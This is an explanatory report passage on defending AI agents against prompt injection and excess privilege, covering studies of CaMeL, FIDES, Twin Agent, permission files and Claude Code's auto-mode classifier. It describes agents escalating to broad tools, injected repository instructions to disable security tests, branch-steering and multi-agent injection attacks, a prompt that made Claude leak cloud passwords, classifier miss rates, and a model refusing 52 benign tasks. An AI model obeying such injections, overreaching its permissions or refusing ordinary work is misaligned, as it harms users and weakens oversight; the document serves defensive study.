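Cutting access would matter less if agents avoided powerful tools they didn't need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether eleven models did so with no attacker involved. Each of the 544 simulated scenarios offered three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could do the job. To answer a question about a calendar, an agent might choose between a tool that reads the calendar and one that opens the whole workspace. The narrow tools sometimes returned temporary faults such as connection errors. An agent failed if it used a broad tool within five turns without first trying all three narrow ones.

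Six of the models failed in more than 30% of scenarios, and the small Qwen3-8B failed in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Tool errors made failures more common. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. The count is strict, since some users would accept an agent changing tools after two errors.

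A policy checker's refusal also reaches the agent as a failed call, so the agent may turn to a broader tool if one is still available. Yang and colleagues tested connection errors, not refusals, but a company that restricts a narrow tool should still check whether a broader one can do the same thing.

In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), Zhang, Fu and colleagues added an attacker and replaced the simulated tools with real ones. They connected agents to ten services, including cloud computing, e-mail and file storage, with 122 tools in total. They combined 100 ordinary requests with 50 hostile instructions, each justified with a plausible reason, and ran 500 attacks on each of four models in each of two modes.

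The attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time on average, with a rate of 90.55% when agents chose each step as they went and 79.05% when they planned the whole task first. Agents hesitated more often over obviously destructive acts, such as deleting data, than over less obvious ones, such as marking unfinished work as done. These rates are far above those in Gray Swan's competition, but Zhang and colleagues wrote the scenarios to favour the attacker and tested no defences. The newest models they tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, are also well behind today's.

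Ordinary requests in the same study needed an average of 5.67 tools across about three services, which makes access hard to cut. An agent with enough access for all such requests has far more than any single one needs, which is the argument for setting access task by task.

### Training a model to prefer narrow tools

Developers can also try to change which tools agents choose. Yang and colleagues first tried training agents to refuse harmful requests. The training achieved that but did little to curb needless broad access: one model's rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5%, and another's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructing agents to prefer narrow tools helped more, but the benefit shrank once tools began to fail.

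They then trained models on this specific choice, rewarding them for finishing tasks with narrow tools and penalising early use of broad ones. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, while its scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool use changed by less than one percentage point.

This kind of training has features of both hardening and restriction, because it changes what the model tries to do in order to reduce the access the agent uses. It can't replace an enforced limit, because an attacker who subverts the agent can still direct it to the broad tool. But it can make the limit easier to impose. If an agent already does nearly all its work with narrow tools, a company can withdraw the broad ones without disrupting much, and can use the agent's logs to identify the tasks that still use them.

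### The coding agent that was fooled

Several limits work together in OpenAI's example from the first section, where a file in a code repository contains instructions for an agent to add an unapproved component and disable a security test. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, a proposed change that someone else has to accept.

Suppose the model believes every word:

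1. The agent tries to add the component. The company's policy refuses, because the component isn't on the approved list.
2. It edits the project so that the security test no longer runs. The repository's rules block the change.
3. It can't put its work into the live product, because its login allows it to propose changes but not to accept them.
4. If some hostile code did run, the limit on outgoing connections would hinder it from sending the company's files away.
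5. The logs record the attempts, so the security team can find the file and remove it.

Limits on an agent's permissions, tools and network access don't depend on the agent noticing that it is being manipulated, but a reviewer would still have to catch a harmful fix that breaks no rule.

Dhuri tested something close to this with current coding agents. In one set of tests, a file recommended an invented package that the task didn't need, and no software was in place to stop the agents from adding it. They added it in 1 of 45 runs. In three other sets, agents met temptations such as a forbidden shortcut to a service, and a software gate in front of the service blocked forbidden requests. The agents tried to do something forbidden in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked all 11 requests. All five attempts came from OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. In 45 comparable runs without the gate, forbidden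 requests reached the service in seven, though the service itself refused three of them.

A written page of rules was less dependable, and it also made one agent's work worse. Two of the rules conflicted on some tasks, and Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, followed the wrong one. Its score on hidden tests of its code fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points. This is one researcher's small study, and a scripting error prevented Dhuri from measuring whether the page changed what agents tried to do at the service. Still, it suggests that companies shouldn't assume written instructions will have little effect on the quality of an agent's work.

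### How restrictions fail

Some permission rules are too broad to restrict anything. Claude Code, for example, lets users approve a command with any arguments, so a single rule can allow every possible Python program. UpGuard (2026), a security company, examined 18,470 permission files that developers had published. It found that 21.3% allowed any use of curl, a command that can download or upload any data, and 22.2% allowed the agent to delete files without asking.

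*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower rate among 2,660 public agent setups. Broad permission to run programs appeared in 2.5% of them, or 12.6% of those with the relevant kind of settings file. UpGuard had counted permission to use "find", a file-search command, as dangerous because it can launch other programs, but the paper points out that Claude Code doesn't extend a general approval of "find" to that use. Neither sample is random, so the true rate is uncertain. A company can check whether its own rules restrict the agent by having the agent's harness attempt a few forbidden actions.

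Data can also leave through a site on the approved list, as in the Claude Cowork case, where the attacker had an account on Anthropic's domain. UpGuard found that 11.4% of files let the agent fetch pages from anywhere or from broad domains such as github.com, where anybody can post. These leaks are hard to spot because the log shows only approved destinations. The company needs to record which account received the data and how much. If its filter can't distinguish the company's account from a stranger's, the company should treat the site as open to attackers.

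Permissions also grow over time, because when a user keeps approving similar actions, Claude Code offers to save a rule that stays in place after the job is over. *Stop asking me* (2026), a guide to these settings, points out that permission lists from different files add together, so a narrow list for one project doesn't cancel a broad one in the user's personal settings. According to Anthropic, a rule that denies an action overrides one that allows it, but UpGuard found deny rules in only 1.1% of the files it examined.

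An agent's abilities can grow even if nobody edits its permissions. Kapner and colleagues found that 9.8% of setups loaded outside tools without specifying a fixed version, so the next installation could bring in different software. Permissions can also accumulate when entries are added to the permission file but never removed. Lakera's *your ai coding assistant just shipped your api keys* reports that, of about 46,500 published software packages, 428 included somebody's saved Claude Code permissions, and 33 of those files contained passwords or keys. Comparing the permission file with the tool log every month would show which entries nobody uses.

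Finally, users switch the limits off. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison told an audience of enthusiasts to always run Claude Code with its permission checks disabled, then told them never to do it. The audience cheered only the first piece of advice. Willison got "enormous value" from unrestricted agents but worried about the risk. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools. It advises telling users which limit stopped a task and what would justify an exception.

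A company can spot people bypassing an agent's restrictions when refusals and approval requests stop but the agent keeps working, or when work moves to personal accounts. It can also search for the commands that disable the checks. Dhuri used one such command for each of the four coding agents, and the one for Codex CLI removed both the product's built-in isolation and its approval prompts. Isolation that the company sets up on the machine would remain.

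## Keeping untrusted content away from decisions to act

The accounts assistant has to read e-mail from strangers and pay invoices, so its owner can't remove either ability. Several designs keep both by splitting the work between two models so that the one reading the mail can't choose which tools to use.

This separation is a kind of hardening. Unlike training or a filter, it can work even if no model recognises the attack, because ordinary software keeps untrusted content away from the model that decides what to do. Some of the designs also restrict the agent with a policy that software checks before each tool call.

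### One model reads and another acts

Willison (2023) proposed the basic arrangement in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that content instead. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes messages between them.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest e-mail:

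1. The privileged model requests the e-mail. The controller fetches it, stores it as VAR1 and tells the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the user sees the summary.

Any hostile instruction in the e-mail reaches only a model without tools. Willison allowed one exception, which is that the controller may tell the privileged model which category a message falls into, such as "invoice" or "newsletter", because the controller can check that the answer comes from a fixed list.

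Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text through would defeat the protection. An attacker could also manipulate a summary to persuade the user to paste private data into a website.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. The privileged model chooses the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in the notes. If an attacker has added text to the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model will send the document there.

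### CaMeL on one request

The DeepMind researchers, Debenedetti and colleagues, designed CaMeL in 2025 to fix this. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it turns a request into a short program. For Bob's document, a simplified program might look like this:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
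address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", notes)
document = fetch(name)
send(document, address)
```

1. The privileged model writes the program after seeing only the user's request and descriptions of the tools.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the notes. It attaches a record to them that says where they came from and who may read them.
3. The quarantined model extracts the document's name and the address. Both inherit the record attached to the notes.
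4. The interpreter fetches the document, which gets its own record.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs the policy for the sending tool. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe these policies as small Python functions that examine the tool call and the records, then allow or refuse the call and give a reason.

A policy might allow the message only if the recipient is on a list of trusted addresses. If the attacker has replaced Bob's address, the new one won't be on the list, so the interpreter can refuse or ask the user.

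The design also improves privacy. The privileged model never receives the notes or the document, so the company that hosts it doesn't either. A smaller model on the user's own computer could read them.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity. The program, written from trusted information alone, fixes which tool calls are possible and in what order. Untrusted content can affect which of the program's branches runs, but it can't add a step. However persuasive the meeting notes are, they can't make the program above delete a file, because no line in it deletes files. The policies also protect against bad data in a permitted step.

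The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. If the user pastes hostile text into the request, the privileged model will read it as an instruction.
- Somebody has correctly decided which sources to trust. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed specified this well enough.
- The interpreter notices every way in which untrusted content affects a value.

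*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) argues that CaMeL's interpreter doesn't fully meet the last assumption, and Peters-Gill and colleagues accept this criticism. Suppose a program sets "approved" to yes and changes it to no only if an e-mail contains an objection. If an attacker removes the objection, the line that changes the value never runs. The interpreter may still record "approved" as trusted, even though the e-mail determined its value.

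The guarantee can also fail when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The main agent got the data from a database agent and included the summary in its written request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read an instruction that an attacker had hidden in the database. As a result, the agent also e-mailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

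The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and its interpreter keeps tool results out of the instructions. In tests with five models on AgentDojo tasks divided among several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent. None of the 4,745 attacks on multi-CaMeL succeeded.

### How much work still gets done

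According to Narisetty and colleagues, the original CaMeL paper reported that the system completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL also processed about 2.8 times as much text, and model providers charge by the amount of text processed.

Peters-Gill and colleagues give results for newer models. The table compares undefended agents with multi-CaMeL when there was no attack. The second set of tasks involved questions about industrial equipment.

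| Model | AgentDojo tasks: undefended | Multi-CaMeL | Equipment tasks: undefended | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 88.4% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 66.0% | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 24.7% | 81.2% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 26.8% | 75.9% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 7.2% | 64.3% | 26.8% |

The two strongest models lost between 7 and 21 percentage points, and the others lost between 21 and 54. These losses should keep shrinking as models get better at writing programs. But Fable 5 lost more than GPT-5.5 on the equipment tasks and less on AgentDojo, so a company can't predict its own loss from a general ranking of models.

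Fable 5's AgentDojo figures cover only 45 tasks. The model refused the other 52, which contained no attack, possibly because it associated the test environment with hostile use. The researchers also ran CaMeL without any policies, so these figures don't include any work lost when a policy blocks an action.

Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a program before seeing the data. In some equipment tasks, one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned similar data instead. The main agent's program then used it as if it were the data requested.

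### Labels for trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a less rigid system developed at Microsoft. The system's planning model chooses one step at a time, and can look at a tool's result before choosing the next step if the result is trusted.

FIDES attaches two labels to each piece of data. One says whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines data *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both were trusted, and

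**readers(x and y together) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)**

where ∩ means the people on both lists. If Ana and Ben may read a contract, and Ben and Carla may read a price list, only Ben may read a summary of both.

Software then enforces two rules. The agent can take an action with serious consequences only if the decision rests on trusted data, and it can send information only to people allowed to read it. The second rule would limit what an attacker could steal, though it wouldn't stop the attacker from subverting the agent.

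If the planning model read an untrusted e-mail, everything it decided afterwards would count as untrusted, and the first rule would block most actions. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted data with a variable name, much as Willison's controller does. The planning model can also have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about the data.

Suppose the user asks the agent to check the last three e-mails and add any requested meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model can only answer yes or no when asked whether there is a request. If yes, it extracts the date and attendees into a form, which the planning model passes to the calendar without reading. An attacker can turn a no into a yes but can't fit an instruction into a one-word answer. The company still has to decide whether to accept that much influence from strangers.

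Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The tests did not use these restricted answers, which few of the tasks needed. The table shows the share of tasks completed with no attack present.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, rules enforced | FIDES, rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
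| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The researchers found no genuine attack successes against either agent when the rules were enforced, but 21 attacks on FIDES succeeded when the rules were off. So the rules provided the security, and hiding untrusted data let the agent do more work while the rules were enforced.

The travel tasks were the exception. The rules allowed many travel tools to run even after the agent had read untrusted content, so they didn't reduce the ordinary agent's performance, while GPT-4o often struggled to use FIDES's variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

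FIDES guarantees less secrecy than its rules might suggest, because it tracks only information that the agent passes on directly. Someone who can see which tools the agent uses may still infer something about the data behind those choices.

### Passing short hints

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, July 2026) presents a system that lets a small amount of free text through. It gives the tools to an acting agent that can't see the untrusted content. A separate exploring agent reads everything but can't take powerful actions. Before each step, the exploring agent looks at what the acting agent has done so far and can send it a short hint about what to do next.

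The hint can be short because it only has to help with one step. The researchers allowed 200 characters in AgentDojo and 100 in their other tests. Software cuts off or blocks longer hints, and a detector checks each one for injected instructions. The design relies on the observation that attackers usually need a long message to subvert a strong model.

| Test and model | Tasks completed: ordinary agent | Twin Agent | Attack success: ordinary agent | Twin Agent |
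|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| Customer records and finance, GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Customer records and finance, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |

CaMeL completed only 30.9% of the same AgentDojo tasks, although Hu and colleagues had reduced the number of times it could retry a plan. Without hints, the bug-fixing agent fixed no bugs because the acting agent couldn't read the bug report. Twin Agent's AgentDojo average also obscures a drop in the share of Slack tasks completed, from 90.5% to 66.7%.

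The attacks in the table came from fixed lists, so the researchers also designed an attack specifically for Twin Agent. They used an attacking model to develop short messages that might persuade the acting agent to do harm, and hid one in each bug report with an instruction for the exploring agent to copy it into the hint. In a separate test, the exploring agent followed such instructions every time. In the full test, hostile hints got past the detector at least once in 57 of 232 tasks, and the acting agent carried out the attack in 11 tasks, or 4.7% of the total.

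None of these 11 attacks worked again when the researchers repeated each one five times. That suggests they succeeded largely by chance, but an attacker who can file hundreds of bug reports needs only one to work. Hu and colleagues say that Twin Agent has no formal guarantee and that a stronger attack might defeat it.

A company can limit the length of the hints. In tests with limits from 50 to 200 characters, longer hints helped the agent complete more tasks but also made attacks more likely to succeed. With limits of 50 or 100 characters, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the ordinary agent.

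Someone also has to decide which content to treat as untrusted. In the bug-fixing test, only the bug report was treated that way, and the acting agent read the code directly. Instructions hidden in a code file, as in OpenAI's example of the unapproved component, would therefore have reached that agent.

### When the plan depends on the reading

Designs that plan before reading untrusted content have the most trouble with tasks whose next step appears only in that content. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 such tasks. For example, a shopping agent might reach the checkout and find a message telling it to log in first. GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks with no defence and none with CaMeL. The three other models in the main comparison also completed none with CaMeL.

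More flexible systems did somewhat better. Progent, which updates its rules as the agent works, completed 3% to 25% of the tasks, depending on the model. DRIFT, which starts with a plan but lets a checker approve changes to it, completed 30% with GPT-4o and allowed 0.8% of attacks to succeed.

CaMeL could still be useful in practice despite its score of zero, because Li and colleagues designed every task to need a change of plan and told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation. AgentDojo has the opposite bias, since by their count only 6 of its 97 tasks need replanning. Costa and colleagues' classification implies that about 20 of AgentDojo's tasks depend on what the agent reads. The two counts probably differ because a program can handle some of those tasks with branches written in advance. A company could sort a sample of its own requests in the same way before choosing a design.

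The clerk's request to "deal with the new mail" is what Ma and colleagues call action-open, so no privileged model could write a complete program for it. The company could instead have the quarantined model sort each message as an invoice, a delivery query or something else. The assistant would run a prepared program for each of the first two types and leave the rest to the clerk. An attacker could still choose which of these options the assistant followed, but couldn't add new ones.

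Hiding content can also lead to worse decisions. In one FIDES test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent couldn't see the transactions' descriptions, which were untrusted, so it judged by the amounts and changed the password. This broke no rule and the benchmark counted it as a success, but the agent could have done the same after seeing a large legitimate payment.

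### Policies that someone has to write

A separate reading model protects the choice of tools, but someone still has to specify which recipients, files and payments are acceptable. Willison admires CaMeL but is nervous about any system that expects users to think about security policies, which he finds hard even after two decades of working on application security. If the policies are too cautious, the agent will keep asking for approval and users may start agreeing to everything.

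Even a simple rule can be hard to get right. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus*, the quarantined model takes a recipient's address from an e-mail, and the address stays labelled as untrusted. A policy that accepted only trusted addresses would always reject it, even if it were genuine. The company would need another reason to trust it, such as a match in its supplier records.

Some useful policies don't fit CaMeL's format. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or passed to specialists before the agent finishes. CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they can't easily require something to happen later. CaMeL also runs its checks during the task, so a long task may fail at the last step after the company has paid for all the earlier ones.

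Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it starts. If any path through the program would break a rule, CaMeLoT shows that path to the privileged model, which can then revise the program. For example, the model could add a missing approval step before the agent disconnects a computer from the network.

### False content in a permitted step

None of these designs can ensure that untrusted information is true. If the user asks for a summary, a hostile e-mail can contain instructions for the quarantined model to leave something out or return nothing. The agent then performs the right steps but gives the user a bad answer. CaMeL doesn't try to prevent this.

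False content can also corrupt the details of an action. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) includes 78 test tasks in which the attacker substitutes a false value for the one the user wanted. Limiting the format of the answer doesn't necessarily prevent this. If the task calls for the name of a software repository, the attacker can supply the name of a different one, and the agent may have nowhere to check the name except the site the attacker has altered.

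CaMeL could stop a forged invoice from making the accounts assistant send an extra payment, but it could not stop the invoice from listing the wrong account.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL for them. The privileged model can't see the screen, so the program it writes has to cover everything the agent might find there. These programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

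The agents' programs were also open to an attack the researchers call branch steering. Most of the programs included a step for dismissing cookie notices. An attacker could put a fake notice in an advertisement, and the agent, still following its program, would click it and land on the attacker's site. A policy can't easily prevent this because the same click does different things on different screens.

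*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a partial remedy called COBRA. It limits which branches the agent may take and what details its actions may contain, then enforces those limits on the requests the agent sends to other services. COBRA needs an approved description of each service, and it can't control channels it doesn't support.

### Fixed attacks and enforced rules

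Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested these systems mainly on fixed lists of attacks, as they did the detectors that Nasr and colleagues later broke. By mid-2026, nobody had independently tested CaMeL, FIDES or similar systems the way Nasr and colleagues tested those detectors.

They also give the main reply to this criticism, which is that evading an enforced rule is different from evading a detector. An attacker can keep rewording a message until a detector misses it, but getting past a rule requires doing harm using only permitted actions, or finding a mistake in the rule, the labels or the software. Narisetty and colleagues consider this plausible but unproven, since their own adaptive attack on Progent was weak.

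The reply is strongest for CaMeL's control over which steps can run. The privileged model finishes the program before the agent opens any hostile content, so rewording an injection cannot change the program. But researchers have already found several ways around it, including the request between two agents and the fake cookie notice. CaMeL's designers also showed that an attacker could leak information by deliberately causing an error. Tests with reworded injections would probably miss problems like these, so testers should concentrate on the labels, the interpreter and the permitted actions.

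The reply is much weaker for Twin Agent because its acting agent reads free text that an attacker may have written. A better-worded hint can still get past the detector and manipulate the acting agent, so Twin Agent needs the same repeated adaptive testing as a hardened model.

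## Deciding what the agent may do without approval

Even with narrower permissions and a protected plan, an agent can still take some risky actions. The accounts assistant, for example, has to pay invoices, and a forged invoice can give it the wrong account number. So the assistant's owner must decide which permitted actions it may take alone and which need a check first.

### Sorting the actions

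The trace already lists what the assistant can do. The company should split any action whose risk varies, because a $40 payment to a regular supplier and a $4,000 payment to a new account use the same tool. It can then ask three questions about each one:

1. How much damage could it do?
2. Could someone reverse it, and until when?
3. How soon would anyone notice an error?

The last two answers have to be considered together. If the bank can recall a payment for two days but the clerk checks the accounts once a month, the payment is irreversible in practice. Checking the accounts daily would make it reversible.

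The answers point to one of five treatments. The dollar limits are invented.

| Treatment | Where it fits | Accounts assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Free execution | Little damage, or damage that is easy to undo | Looking up a supplier or saving a draft |
| Delayed execution with undo | Someone will notice an error before the delay ends | Paying a regular supplier up to $5,000, held until the clerk's check the next morning |
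| Automatic review | Moderate damage, and too many actions for a person to check | Replying to a supplier |
| Human approval | Serious damage that is hard to undo, and few enough actions to check properly | Paying a new account, or more than $5,000 |
| Prohibition | Serious damage, and the job doesn't need the action | Sending out customer records |

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses a harm scale that also depends on reversibility. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

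Claude Code sorts actions in a similar way in auto mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files without a check. It can also edit files in the project folder, because the user can restore earlier versions from version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside that folder go to an automatic reviewer unless a narrow rule already allows them.

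### Why asking about everything fails

A cautious company might skip the sorting and have the agent ask before every action. Claude Code originally came close to this, asking before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found from usage data that users approved about 93% of these requests. In August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. It gave no sample size for either figure.

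A high approval rate doesn't prove users are careless. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests they read plans more closely than requests. But they may have rejected many of those plans because they preferred another approach.

In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

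The testers had no code of their own to lose, so people may be more careful at work. Still, the decline suggests that each unnecessary request makes people less likely to review the next important one properly.

That decline can make a check not worth its cost. A check on an action saves, on average,

**chance the action is harmful × damage × share of harmful actions the reviewer catches**

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is false and costs $50,000, and checking each payment takes $5 of a clerk's time. A clerk who catches 17% of false payments saves an average of $8.50 per check, more than the $5 it costs. A clerk who catches 5% saves only $2.50. If one reply in 1,000 is misleading and costs $2,000, even a perfect reviewer saves only $2 per reply. Asking the clerk to approve replies too would therefore waste money, and it would make the clerk worse at checking payments.

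Isolation can remove many of these requests. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that running commands in a sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. Inside the sandbox, Claude can change files in its working folder and connect to approved servers without asking, and the user gets a request only when Claude tries to go beyond those limits. The figure comes from Anthropic's internal use, and the company didn't say how many people the figure covered or how it made the comparison. Another company's reduction will depend on how often its agents need something outside the sandbox.

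Some users switch off approval requests. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled. Cosmic, a software company summarising an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% for people who have used the product 750 times. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they may still be supervising it, but interrupting works only if they notice the problem in time.

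Approval also requires expertise. Anthropic thinks developers can usually judge a shell command, but it doesn't expect the same of the office workers who use Claude Cowork, so it recommends fixed limits for them instead. Likewise, the accounts clerk can judge "pay $3,200 to a new account for Acme" much better than the database command that would make the payment.

### What organisations already allow

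*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 people who make decisions about IT and security. Seventy per cent said their organisations now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier.

That could be good or bad, depending on the actions. The 70% would include a company that stopped requiring approval for file searches as well as one that stopped requiring it for payments. More worryingly, about three in ten would let an agent investigate a security problem or change a live system with nobody checking its work. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, so many would also struggle to find an error afterwards.

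About a quarter of respondents named defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, fewer than chose any other control. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that companies plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio sells software that contains attackers by dividing up networks, so it benefits when companies worry about unrestricted agents. The survey is best read as industry research, and its percentages as a rough guide.

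### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission requests with two automatic checks. Injection probes check what the agent reads, and a separate model, the action classifier, judges what the agent tries to do.

Anthropic describes the classifier's work like this:

1. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or anything its tools returned.
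2. A quick first pass answers only yes or no, and leans towards blocking.
3. If the first pass objects, the classifier looks again and reasons in writing before it decides.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and can try something safer.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the user takes over.

If the classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, the agent can't use them to talk it into a bad decision. Leaving out tool results keeps hostile web pages and e-mails from reaching the classifier directly. Anthropic tried including both, and the classifier became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

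| Test | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff: harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass makes the product much less annoying but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is also imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases, about nine of which were missed. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

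In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. The accounts assistant could have the same problem. If the clerk says "pay the new invoices" and one is forged, paying it matches the request, and the classifier can't read the invoice.

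A reviewer that relies on the user's wishes can also do little when an attacker has fooled the user. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude a prompt that, among ordinary set-up steps, told it to send cloud passwords to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have stopped the attack. It has since instructed auto mode's classifier never to approve sending secrets outside, even at the user's request, but the classifier still has to detect such attempts.

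### Why it became the default

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic argued that auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through approval requests, and that it let the agent work longer without interruption.

The main evidence is the experiment with paid testers. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode had allowed, so having them review every command as well would have raised the total only to 943.

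Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because a model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

The classifier has also improved through testing against simulated attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Apollo had not shared, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but began to miss about 2%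 of those it had previously caught.

Anthropic sells the product and gains when people use agents for longer, so independent tests would be valuable. Other companies are also adopting automatic review. Cursor, a rival coding tool, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. These figures show that automatic review can be convenient, but not how many dangerous actions it misses.

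Auto mode is still not better than a careful expert. Anthropic says it shouldn't replace a person's careful checks where a mistake would do serious harm, and advises users to check important changes to live systems themselves. This fits the sorting above, where a person approves only the few actions that deserve close attention.

### What zero in 110 supports

In the browser test in Anthropic's September 2026 system card, 2.64% of attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded without safeguards, and at least one attempt succeeded in 10 of the 110 scenarios. With auto mode on, none succeeded.

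The true rate could still be above zero. If attackers could beat auto mode in a share *p* of comparable scenarios, the chance of seeing no failure in 110 would be (1 − *p*)^110. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of that result is

**1 − 0.05^(1/110) ≈ 2.7%**

At 95% confidence, the result supports a claim that attackers would succeed in at most about 2.7% of comparable scenarios, given ten attempts at each. The bound is based on the number of scenarios rather than all 1,100 attempts because the ten attempts in each scenario are too alike to count as independent tests. Using every attempt would give a misleading bound ten times lower.

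The result is weaker evidence about auto mode itself, because the model alone resisted the attacks in 100 of the scenarios. Auto mode stopped the attacks in the other ten, but by the same calculation, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

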